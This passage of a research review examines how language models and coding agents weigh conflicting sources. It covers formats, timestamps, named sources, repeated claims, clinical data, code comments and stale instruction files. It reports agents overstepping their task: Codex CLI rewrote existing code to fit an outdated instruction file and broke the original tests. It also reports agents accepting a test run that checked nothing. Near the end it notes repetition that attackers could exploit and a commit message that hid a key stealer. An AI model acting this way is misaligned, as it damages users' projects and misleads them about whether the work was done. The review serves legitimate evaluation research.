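| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 32.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 7.6% | 52.4% |

Wrong triples hurt all 12 models more than wrong text did, so the models seem to have relied more on the triples. But an answer counts as correct only if it contains the right answers and nothing else. A model that reports both values therefore fails, even though reporting both might be an agent's most useful response to a disputed invoice.

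The preference for triples also depended on whether the models reasoned before answering. When Zhao and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, 11 of the 12 models did better when the triple was wrong, but weaker ones such as Qwen3-8B did worse when the text was wrong. The models often said they trusted the text because it was detailed. In one case, a triple correctly gave New York City as the place where Richard Nixon died, while a passage of about 200 words gave Los Angeles. GPT-4o gave both cities when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it decided that the detailed passage was more reliable and answered Los Angeles.

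Simple questions had fewer than two triples each on average, yet models often favoured these triples over a much longer text. This doesn't fit a simple rule that models prefer whichever source contains more. A triple that states exactly what the question asks for may be persuasive because it is so relevant. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) found that, among web pages, relevance to the question swayed models considerably more than stylistic features such as references.

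Format can change a model's answers even when the sources agree. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) uploaded the same 1,000 cases to four commercial services as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV, a common format for exporting database tables. The services' decisions differed between formats in 41% of cases. On one set of medical and demographic records, average accuracy was 93% with plain text and 68% with CSV.

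The size of this effect depended heavily on the service. On medical exam questions, switching from plain text to CSV lowered GPT-4o's score by 52 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 25, but Gemini 2.0 Flash lost only about one point and Qwen-Long gained slightly. Each service has its own software for reading uploaded files, so the models may not have caused all the losses. Some of the 41% would have occurred anyway, because the services often gave different answers when the researchers uploaded the same file again.

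Stronger models may be less sensitive to format. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) compared seven ways of writing out a knowledge graph. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst formats was 0.160 for mid-tier models and 0.062 for frontier models. Its questions involved no conflicts, so it does not show whether frontier models are also less biased towards one format when sources in different formats conflict.

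Which source a model favours can also change from one test to another. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) studied conflicts between text and images and found that the preferred side changed with the dataset and with the order and composition of the evidence. It concludes that such a preference is better understood as a product of the test than as a fixed property of the model.

### From encyclopaedic facts to business records

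A model may already know facts about politicians and films, but it has no memory of whether a particular customer cancelled, and this difference could affect the result. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, found signs that models fall back on memory when a table contradicts familiar facts about football clubs and players. Liu and colleagues filtered out the facts that each model knew, which makes their test more like the invoice case.

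In other respects, the experiment is a poor match for a conflict between a status field and a support note. A status field often reaches a model as a label and a value, such as `account_status = active`. This looks most like an infobox, the format that did worst against text when the facts were the same, which would favour the support note. But a support note may be a single sentence, without the detail that seems to have helped the longer passages. The agent may also know that the field comes from the company's billing system, whereas the infoboxes in the experiment came with no information about their source.

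## Whether models heed dates, warnings and named sources

Real records usually come with some sign of how far to trust them, such as the time of an entry, a warning about missing data, or the name of whoever supplied the information. The passages in the format experiments lacked such signs, but other experiments add them to two conflicting sources to test whether language models use them.

### One hidden trajectory, two accounts

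Carletti and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, generated their own data so they would always know which source was right. Each case has a hidden "risk" between 0 and 1 that changes every minute, like a patient's risk of deteriorating. The model reads evidence up to a given minute and predicts whether the risk one minute later will be high (above 0.5) or low.

The researchers' program first chooses whether a case is high or low risk. It sets the final risk between 0.85 and 0.95 for a high case and between 0.05 and 0.15 for a low one, so no case is close to the threshold. It then picks a slope of up to 0.05 a minute in either direction and works backwards through the 16 preceding minutes, adding random noise at each step. If a series leaves the range from 0 to 1, the program discards it and tries again.

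These values form the numerical account. The program produces the written account by filling in templates that describe where a series started, how it moved and which side of the threshold it ended on, without giving any numbers. To make the two accounts of the same minutes conflict, it keeps the original values but generates a second series with the opposite outcome and summarises that one instead.

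| Setting | What the model reads | Which source is right |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | Numbers and a summary for the same minutes | The numbers in some cases, the summary in others |
| Recency | Numbers and a summary from different times, both with timestamps | The more recent one |
| Reliability | Numbers and a summary for the same minutes, one of them visibly faulty | The other one |
| Tool forecast | Numbers or a summary, plus a forecasting tool's prediction | The numbers or summary, never the forecast |

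In the reliability setting, faulty numerical data is missing half its values, and a faulty summary ends with a warning that it came from partially corrupted data.

The researchers tested seven open-weight models on 2,000 cases per setting. Four were Qwen3 models of different sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the other three came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. All are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The models had to choose between "A" and "B", and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two letters, so the models could not reason first or report the conflict.

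### Which cues the models followed

All seven models were nearly always right when given only the correct source. Their errors when sources conflicted therefore came mostly from choosing the wrong source, although Llama and Mistral were slightly weaker at reading the numbers.

Without a cue, the Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, Llama and Mistral leaned towards the text, and Gemma was the most balanced. Qwen3-8B had favoured text over tables in the format experiments, so a model's preference can reverse when the material changes. Accuracy means little here, because nothing in the prompt shows which source is right. A model that follows the numbers 80% of the time will score about 80% when the numbers are correct and 20% when the summary is correct. No method of choosing could average more than 50% across the two cases.

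Dates had the strongest and most consistent effect. When sources had timestamps, most models reliably followed the more recent one. They were less consistent about avoiding a source with a reliability warning.

The models did worst with the forecasts. Qwen3 and Gemma often had near-zero accuracy when the forecast came after the observations, meaning they almost always followed the tool. Llama and Mistral followed it much less often. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently better than smaller ones in these tests.

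### What the cues were worth

Following the newer source was the right policy in the recency setting. In one of the paper's examples, a series of readings ends at 0.96 at 14:09, a summary ends at a low level at 14:33, and the question is about the risk at 14:34. The risk can drift by 0.05 a minute, enough to cross the entire scale in 25 minutes, so the readings are poor evidence about 14:34.

How much a record's date should count depends on how quickly the fact changes. A date of birth doesn't change, so it doesn't matter how long ago it was recorded. A customer's status can change quickly. Suppose a company loses 5% of its customers each month. If someone confirmed four days ago that a customer was active, the chance that the customer has since left is below 1%. If that confirmation is two years old, the chance is about 71%.

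The Oxford test can't show whether models make this adjustment, because the newer source was always right. A model that always followed the latest timestamp would answer every question correctly, but it would also accept a billing field that a migration program had stamped 12 March without checking its value.

The lower scores for reliability are harder to interpret because one of the two warnings, missing values, is weak. In another example, a machine's risk readings are 0.36, three missing values, 0.19, 0.15, 0.16 and a final missing value. The summary describes a risk that ended high, and the benchmark counts "high" as correct. But the risk would have had to rise from 0.16 to above 0.5 in two minutes, which is practically impossible in the process that generated the data. The surviving readings must therefore be wrong, but missing values are no reason to think so, and a model that sensibly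 trusted the readings lost marks.

The warning about corrupted data is a better reason for doubt, since corrupted data can produce a false summary. Even so, a warning should usually reduce a source's weight, but not to zero. Suppose the employee's cancellation note ends with "bad line, please confirm", and that notes like this are five times as likely to be mistaken. In the earlier calculation, the note's likelihood ratio falls from 60 to 12, and the probability of cancellation from 49% to 16%. The field alone gave 1.6%, so the note still matters a great deal, and phoning the customer is still the cheapest option.

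Explicitly telling a model which source to trust may not be enough either. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) found that speech models followed written text over a conflicting recording even when told to trust the recording. Further training of only the layer that connects the audio to the language model made them follow the text more often, while training the language model itself roughly halved this tendency. The problem therefore seems to lie more in how the language model weighs its inputs than in how accurately the system recognizes speech.

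The models made their clearest mistakes with the forecasts. According to the prompt, the tool had analysed the same observations the model was reading, so its forecast added no new ones. Nothing in the readings suggested the sudden change that the forecast implied, typically from around 0.9 to 0.35 or less within a minute. An agent would make a similar mistake if it treated a score of "96% likely to be active" as confirmation of the status field when a program had calculated the score from that field.

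However, some deference to a forecasting tool is reasonable, because a good one may predict a series better than a small language model. The forecasts in this test were always wrong, so the near-zero scores measure how completely a model defers to the tool. A model that followed every forecast would have scored close to 100% if they had all been right. A company would need to know the tool's track record to judge how much harm such deference does.

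Larger models can also rely too heavily on the evidence they are given. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave several frontier models counterfactual medical evidence. The models overwhelmingly accepted it, even when it was dangerous or implausible, and answered confidently without caveats.

### The effect of order

The order of the sources in the prompt affected nearly all the models in the Oxford study. The later source generally had more influence, and text gained more than numbers from coming last. Qwen3 and Gemma did much better against the false forecasts when the observations came after the forecasts.

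A source's position in a prompt is different from its date. The order in which an agent's software fetches the billing record and the support notes is not evidence of whether the customer cancelled, so the agent should give the same answer in either order.

Other irrelevant details also changed the results. Carletti and colleagues varied the wording of the domain (a patient, a machine or a financial asset), the order and lettering of the answers, and the length of the series. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for conflicts where the numbers were right and there was no cue.

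| Model | Domain | Answer order and letters | Length of series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 20 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 17 | 8 |

Changing the order and letters of the answers shifted Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 20 points when sources conflicted, but by only about one point when it had a single source. Gemma was the most stable model in the main tests but the most sensitive to the length of the series, a weakness that a single-source test would also have missed.

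A company can check whether the order of the sources affects the model's answer by asking the same question twice, with the sources swapped the second time. If the answer changes, the agent should treat the matter as unsettled.

### Named sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether a model's answer depends on who supplied the information. They used fictional people, buildings, products and other subjects so that the models could not rely on memory. Both sides of each conflict were tables with the same layout, so a preference for one format cannot explain the results. In one pair, the tables about a woman called Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. The researchers made 7,440 such pairs from 373 subjects.

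They then attributed each table to an invented source, which could be a government body ("Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), a newspaper, a named person or a social media account. Thirteen open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, answered multiple-choice questions about the tables. As in the Oxford study, the researchers used the probabilities of the answer letters and did not let the models reason first.

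They measured source preference as a change in probability:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

In an invented example, a model reads the two tables without sources and gives the letter A a probability of 0.44 and B a probability of 0.36, with the remaining 0.20 going to other words. A's share of the total for the two letters is 0.44/0.80, or 0.55. When the researchers attribute table A to the registry and table B to a social media account, A's share rises to 0.70. The preference for the registry is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, or 15 points. A negative result would be a preference for the social media account.

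The subtraction removes much of the model's bias towards the first or second table, because that bias affects both measurements. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one labelled "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked government sources first, newspapers second, and individuals last, whether named people or social media accounts. Eleven of the models ranked both government sources and newspapers above both kinds of individual.

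All the models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. To test whether large numbers alone caused this, the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, and the preference disappeared. Age, gender and academic titles had only weak effects.

For a disputed account, this ranking might favour the billing database, because it belongs to an institution and the note comes from one employee. The format experiments showed a preference for text, which would favour the note. Neither preference is a good reason to believe a particular record about a customer. No source in the study had a track record, so nobody could say how strongly a model should prefer the registry. A reader might sensibly trust a civil registry about a date of birth, but the registry has no such advantage on a person's current job.

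Asking a model which source it trusts is an unreliable way to predict what it will do. The researchers asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them conflicting tables. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and comparison type, the stated preference matched the direction of the one the model showed when tables conflicted, but was stronger. In another 38, the model clearly favoured one side when asked and the other when it answered from the tables.

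### The option not to answer

In another test, the models could also choose "Can't be answered". This was the best answer when the tables had no sources, because nothing distinguished them. The results table gives the average probability of that choice.

| Model | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.9% | 41.5% |
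| Qwen2.5 72B | 29.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Seven other models | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–3.8% |

Seven of the 13 models almost never abstained, even though they had no basis for choosing. Most of the seven were small, but they included OLMo 2 32B. When the sources were named, abstention fell clearly in only two models and rose by about ten points in two others. It should have become less common, because naming the sources gives a model some reason to choose.

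### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether repeating a claim could overcome the models' preference for government sources. They set one government table against social media sources in three arrangements and measured how far each moved the models towards social media. The baseline was one government table against one social media table.

| Social media side | Average shift towards social media |
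|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above one table | 6.2 points |
| One user's table shown twice | 30.0 points |

Showing the table twice made every model favour social media over the government source, even when both copies came from the same user. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect, and the models still favoured the government source.

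The models responded about five times as strongly to a second copy of one user's table as to a second user who independently reached the same conclusion. This is nearly the reverse of how they should weigh the two, since only the second user adds new evidence (the copy has a likelihood ratio of 1). Notes that a doctor copied forward could mislead an agent with this weakness, and an attacker could exploit it deliberately.

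Repetition could also reverse the preference for named sources. When a claim without a source appeared twice in the prompt, most models chose it over an attributed one.

The researchers added an instruction to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model consistently returned to its original ranking.

They had more success with further training, which they tried on Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. An unchanged copy of the model, the teacher, received each conflict without repetition, while the copy being trained, the student, received it with one table repeated. They trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities. A smaller part of the training kept the student's answers close to the teacher's when neither input contained any repetition.

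The training data contained 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and named people. The researchers tested the student on government and social media sources, which it had not seen in training. They also combined the training with an instruction to consider credibility.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government without repetition, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
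| Government and no source | 45.9 points | 9.6 points | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Government and social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

Training reduced the effect of repetition by almost 80% in both cases. It also weakened the original preference for government tables over unattributed ones, but strengthened the preference for government tables over social media. The result is promising for a training run of less than an hour, but it covers only one small model and exact copies of tables, which a simple program could remove anyway. The researchers did not test their method on reworded copies.

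### Calm patients with low blood pressure

Synthetic data leave out much of what makes real records difficult. Two recent studies use data from real patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive care database that Kwon and colleagues' annotators checked by hand. Neither compares a field with a note, but both test how models handle conflicting evidence.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, selected patients who seemed comfortable but had low blood pressure. Three conditions had to hold during the same hour:

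- the patient reported no pain, with a score of 0 out of 10;
- staff rated the patient as calm or lightly sedated, and not agitated or deeply sedated;
- average arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg, a common warning level, for more than five minutes in total.

All three measures are structured fields, although the first records the patient's own report and the second a judgment by staff.

The models had to predict whether the patient's organ function would get worse in the next 12 hours. A patient counted as worse if their SOFA score, a standard measure that adds up the dysfunction of six organ systems, rose by at least two points in that time. Because the correct answer came from later measurements, no one had to decide in advance which of the conflicting signs was right.

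Of the 25,090 eligible patient-hours, only 2,179 (8.7%) led to a deterioration. Always believing the blood pressure would have been wrong about 91% of the time, while always believing the calm appearance would have been right that often but missed every patient who got worse. As with the invoice, the choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. Treating every such patient as if they would deteriorate makes sense if missing a deterioration is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

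The MIMIC-DOS test set has 500 cases with a deterioration and 500 without. Each model received 22 items of information per case, including the three above along with heart rate, temperature and laboratory results. The researchers also tried having three models vote or debate.

The last method was CARE, the researchers' own system. It combines a local model with GPT-5, which never sees the patient's measurements:

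1. GPT-5 writes a scale of five states, from very likely stable to very likely worsening. A local program places the patient on it.
2. The local model decides which further measurements it needs and retrieves them.
3. GPT-5 learns only the patient's current state and the types of measurement available, and suggests which changes of state to consider. The local program updates the state using the actual values.
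4. The local model makes a decision, and a program checks that the measurements support any alarm.

| Method | Deteriorations caught | Stable patients identified | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B alone | 19.8% | 83.4% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5 122B alone | 38.0% | 60.0% | 49.0% |
| LLaDA2.1-Flash alone | 93.9% | 6.9% | 50.4% |
| Vote by all three | 42.9% | 56.0% | 49.4% |
| Debate, then a vote | 27.5% | 74.4% | 50.9% |
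| Debate, then the most confident answer | 33.6% | 66.2% | 49.9% |
| CARE with GPT-OSS | 52.2% | 57.0% | 54.6% |
| CARE with Qwen3.5 | 65.2% | 35.6% | 50.4% |
| CARE with LLaDA | 62.3% | 36.6% | 49.5% |

Guessing would average 50%, so no single model did meaningfully better than chance. The models differed mainly in how often they flagged patients. LLaDA flagged nearly every patient, while GPT-OSS flagged fewer than one in five. Neither rate shows that the model took each patient's signs into account.

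CARE with GPT-OSS did best, but its three-point lead over GPT-OSS alone could be due to chance in a test of this size. Most of the gain came without GPT-5's help. With only the second and fourth steps, which use the local model, the average was 54.1%.

The poor results may have little to do with conflicting evidence. The researchers also tested the three models on 200 patients whose bedside signs and blood pressure were both worrying, and the models averaged between 49.0% and 51.5%, about the same as before. The task is also hard. A random forest, a conventional statistical method, reached only 60.7% on the main test after training on 400 labelled cases. The 22 items may contain too little information about the next 12 hours.

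### Similar patients with different diagnoses

The other study, *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), looked for contrasts between patients. No two sources in a single record contradict each other. A model reads up to 448 measurements and other details from a patient's first day in intensive care and answers whether the patient has a particular diagnosis from a list of 200.

For each diagnosis, the researchers paired patients who had it with similar patients who didn't, and also paired dissimilar patients who both had it. They judged similarity by the 20 measurements that best predicted the diagnosis. The similar pairs are relevant to the invoice because an agent may also have to notice one decisive entry, such as a cancellation note, that distinguishes two otherwise similar customer records.

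The table gives results for six of the 13 models. "Both right" is the share of pairs in which the model answered correctly for both patients.

| Model | Single patients | Similar pairs, each answer | Similar pairs, both right | Dissimilar pairs, each answer | Dissimilar pairs, both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.2% | 67.7% | 36.6% | 51.7% | 29.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 52.2% | 60.2% | 33.4% | 50.6% | 39.8% |
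| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.7% | 60.7% | 30.5% | 52.9% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.8% | 61.8% | 30.0% | 48.3% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 57.4% | 31.3% | 40.6% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7% | 58.1% | 20.4% | 36.6% | 22.1% |

Tossing a coin for each patient would get both answers right in 25% of pairs, so even the best models were not far above chance. In the similar pairs, a model that always answered "no" would get half the individual answers right but never both answers in a pair, so the scores for pairs are more informative than the scores for individual answers.

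Some of the reported results are inconsistent. The abstract describes a substantial drop in performance on both kinds of pairs, but all 13 models had higher individual accuracy on the similar pairs than on single patients. For the dissimilar pairs, the paper reports that Mistral 7B got 15.6% of individual answers right and both answers right in 28.0% of pairs, which is impossible if the figures describe the same answers. The formula for the paper's combined robustness score uses the results for pairs, but the published values match the individual accuracies. Following the formula lowers the best score, HuatuoGPT's, from 0.29 to 0.19.

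The models missed diagnoses much more often than they invented them. GPT-4o recognised 50% of the cases with the diagnosis and 85% of those without it. Yu and colleagues describe this as a bias towards "healthy" answers. They found that lowering the threshold for a "yes" from 0.5 to between 0.43 and 0.48 raised the share of diagnoses found by 10 to 15 percentage points. But leaning towards "no" can be reasonable, because most patients don't have any given condition among the 200, and the prompt didn't include how common the diagnosis was in the test.

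The answers counted as correct came from the diagnosis codes for each stay, which are often incomplete. Three doctors judged that the structured data were sufficient for reliable diagnosis, but the list of conditions includes sleep disorders and degeneration of the neck vertebrae, which are hard to detect from a day of blood tests and vital signs. The codes also cover the whole stay, so a condition that began on the third day counts as present on the first. If a patient had a condition that nobody coded, a model that correctly identified it would be marked wrong.

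## Code and configuration against comments and documentation

A program's code determines what the program does, so it can't be wrong about that in the way a status field can be wrong about whether a customer has left. A comment is a note that programmers leave in the code. The computer ignores it, but it may be a better guide than the code to what the programmers wanted.

Suppose a program that collects card payments contains this line:

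`timeout = 30  # wait up to 60 seconds for the bank`

The program gives up after 30 seconds, but the comment says 60. If the bank sometimes takes 45 seconds to respond, the 30 is a bug, and the comment may be the only sign of it in the file. But perhaps an engineer cut the wait from 60 seconds to 30 last year because customers were leaving the payment page, and forgot to update the comment. In that case, an agent that changed the number to match the comment would bring the old problem back.

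The title of a 2007 paper by Tan, Yuan and colleagues, *iComment: Bugs or Bad Comments?*, poses the question of which is wrong when code and a comment disagree. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* that neither source is authoritative without outside evidence. Version history can provide such evidence, since it shows who changed each line, when, and with what explanation. If the last change replaced 60 with 30 in the code and left the comment alone, the comment is probably out of date. If one person wrote both at the same time, a slip is more likely, and it could be in either the code or the comment.

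The number and the comment may also be compatible. The program might try twice, for 30 seconds each time. Or a setting in another file might replace the 30 with 60 when the program starts, and then the agent is comparing the comment with a number the running program never uses.

Which source matters more depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who asks how long the program waits needs the 30, while someone who asks why payments are failing also needs to hear about the 60.

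Comments help most when they give information that the code doesn't. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that a written description helped a small model with a coding task only if it stated an intention or requirement that the code didn't reveal. The most useful comments are therefore also the hardest to check against the code.

### Misleading comments

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CODECRASH*, tested whether false comments stop models from understanding code. Each of their 1,279 questions contained a Python function and an input, and asked what the function would return. The researchers then added one of three kinds of false text, none of which changed the answer:

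- comments that misdescribed the code, such as a remark that a function returns zero for every input;
- similar remarks in print statements, which display text when the program runs;
- a comment with a specific wrong answer, such as "The return value is 3" when it is 2.

The tests covered 17 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

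| False text | Answering at once | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in comments | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| Descriptions in print statements | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| A wrong answer in a comment | 11.1 | 4.6 |

Reasoning helped more than the second row suggests, because it also raised the models' scores on the original code. GPT-4o's score, for example, rose from 69% to 92%. The average loss from print statements fell from 24% to 20% of the score on the original code.

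In one case, GPT-4o had to work out the contents of a dictionary, a list of labels and values that a function builds from its inputs. The model traced the code and reached the right result, but then gave a wrong answer based on a comment that the crucial step had no effect. Its written reasoning never mentioned the comments, so a reader would have had trouble finding the source of the error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a similar mistake when it calculated a result of 4 but answered 3, the number in the comment.

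Telling models to ignore the comments made almost no difference when they answered without reasoning first. It helped more when they reasoned first, raising DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the harder set of questions from 70% to 82%, which was still below the 92% it scored when the code had no false comments.

Lam and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length. Comments with wrong answers lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B by about two points or less, but both models wrote roughly two to three times as much before answering. On four questions, QwQ-32B wrote more than 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) questioning a correct result. OpenAI's o3-mini lost 11 points on the easier questions and 20 on the harder ones at its low effort setting, and 13 and 28 points at its high setting. More reasoning therefore doesn't reliably protect a model from a false comment.

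False descriptions made little difference in the reverse task, which asked for an input that would produce a given output. Several inputs may be valid, so a model that skipped part of the code because of a comment could still find one.

Every question in CodeCrash is about what the code does, so following a comment that contradicts the code is always a mistake, though this is less clear for other tasks. Abdelsalam and colleagues tested four older models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on matching and conflicting versions of 45 short functions. In a conflicting version, a comment might contain "odd" where the code selected even numbers. The models often followed the misleading words when they predicted a function's output and when they wrote unit tests (short programs that check whether a function works). The researchers kept only examples that caused a conflict for at least one of the models,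 so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary code.

They counted a unit test as correct if it matched the code. But a programmer looking for bugs needs tests that match the intended behavior. If the 30 in the payment program is a typo, a test that expects 60 seconds will fail and reveal it. A test that expects 30 will pass, and will later fail if someone corrects the number.

### Outdated instruction files

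Newer coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI have another source of written claims about code. They begin each session by reading a file of project instructions, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one of these files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories.

These files go out of date like any other note. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) used a program to find references to code that no longer existed, and flagged at least one in 23.0% of 356 repositories. A manual check of 50 flagged references found that only 32 pointed to missing code, but the program also missed any that developers had added after creating the file. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) followed 44,732 statements about where files and folders were, all correct when written. Only 1,151 (2.6%)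 became wrong during the study. Developers fixed 61% of those, mostly in the same change that moved the code, but the rest tended to stay wrong.

Outdated instructions are therefore fairly rare, but agents tend to follow them. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, gave agents a written standard that contradicted the project's working code, for example on whether to store money as whole cents or as decimals. The agents followed the standard on every disputed point in all 39 trials, even when it required the worse practice. In a further test, agents used the better form in 100% of decisions with a good standard, 33% with no standard, and 0% with a bad one. The code used the better form in every case, so the 33% suggests that agents learn little from example code even when nothing contradicts it.

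Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found nearly the same result with current models. They built 40 small Python projects in which the code used one convention and the instruction file required another, such as a different way of displaying messages. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project. Without further guidance, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices.

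Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway, except on conventions about money and configuration, where it followed the file less than half the time. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. It also rewrote existing code to fit the file's conventions in 20 runs, and 17 of those runs broke the project's original tests.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The agent's software presents the file as instructions, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a command hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. An outdated description of the code also gets this higher priority if it is in the instruction file.

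To test this, they added a sentence to the user's instructions telling the agent to follow the existing code when documentation and code disagree, and to list the inconsistencies it found. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, both agents reported conflicts in every run, and all the tests passed.

However, the experiment assumes that the file is outdated. A team that had just decided to change its conventions, and had updated the instructions first, could have the same files. The added sentence would then make agents copy the practice the team wanted to abandon. Asking agents to list inconsistencies is useful in both situations, but the rule about which source to follow is right only when the file is outdated.

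An agent can detect a wrong file path more easily than an outdated convention, because it gets an error when it uses the path. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three real instructions that became wrong when developers moved files. Across 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed bugs in each project with the instruction left outdated, corrected or removed. The table shows the runs with outdated instructions.

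| Outdated instruction | Runs that used the old path | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 |

The agents used an outdated line when their task required what the line described. No task required the file in the last row, so that row's result doesn't mean that wrong locations are generally harmless.

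The most troubling case was the test command, which pointed to a folder that no longer existed and so ran no tests. The agents had also passed its output through a second program to shorten it, and the system reported success because that program worked. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with this instruction, the first check of the finished repair tested nothing. Sonnet recovered, but needed about two extra tool calls per run.

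Agents used an outdated path in 133 runs. They told the user about it in 21 of those runs, and they never corrected the file or suggested that someone should. Removing the bad instruction helped less than correcting it, because agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of the 80 runs for the second instruction.

All these agents had to decide whether to follow a document. They could also use a document to find mistakes in the code, but *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found no instance of this in the real development sessions it examined.

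### Detecting outdated comments and commit messages

Some programs check for outdated comments when a programmer changes the code. They read the old code, the new code and the comment, and predict whether the comment is now wrong.

The main difficulty has been finding reliable examples. A widely used collection, JITDATA, contains 40,688 cases from 1,518 Java projects. It labels a comment as wrong if a programmer changed it along with the code, on the assumption that the code change had made the old comment wrong. *CCISOLVER* (Zhong, Huo and colleagues, 2025) checked 600 of the comments labelled as wrong and found that 274 (45.7%) were not. In most of these cases, the programmer had only added or removed detail, for example by shortening "Removes the account with the primary key from the database" to "Removes the account from the database".

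Zhong and colleagues produced a cleaner dataset of 22,360 cases, on which their detector had an F1 score of 89.5%. *Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2025) raised this to 93.4% with a model of only 220 million parameters. Its method marks each piece of changed code as added, deleted or replaced, which makes it easier to connect each edit with the words it affects. The model outperformed three code models about 30 times its size by 4% to 11%. The larger models were trained on the same examples, but with a low-compute method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. The result shows the value of a specialised design, but doesn't show how well the strongest current models would do.

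A score of 93% would also be less impressive in everyday use, because JITDATA was balanced so that about half its comments are outdated, whereas most code changes probably leave the comment correct. If 50 of every 1,000 changes make a comment outdated, a detector that catches 93% of outdated comments and wrongly flags 7% of good ones will raise about 47 correct alarms and 67 false ones.

These detectors also treat every mismatch as a bad comment. That is reasonable just after a deliberate change to the code, but it rules out the other possibility in iComment's title, a bug in the code. The second part of Zhong and colleagues' system, for instance, rewrites the comment (successfully in 65% of cases, according to human judges) and never the code. *CASCADE* (2026) looks for mismatches by generating tests. If a test based on the documentation fails, someone still has to decide whether to change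 the documentation or the code.

Commit messages, in which programmers describe each change they make, can be wrong too. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 change to a popular JavaScript library whose message presented it as a routine update. The change added a component with a hidden program for stealing Bitcoin keys, and nobody noticed it for months.

The detection test used 32,160 genuine messages and 19,967 false ones, which Claude Sonnet 4 created with edits such as changing a file name or the stated purpose, or mentioning a change that never happened. Six open-weight models then judged whether each message matched the code.

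| Model | Genuine messages accepted | False messages caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 89.1% | 79.9% | 85.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 82.7% | 85.1% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.5% | 73.1% | 83.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 84.6% | 59.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.7% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% | 22.1% | 62.8% |

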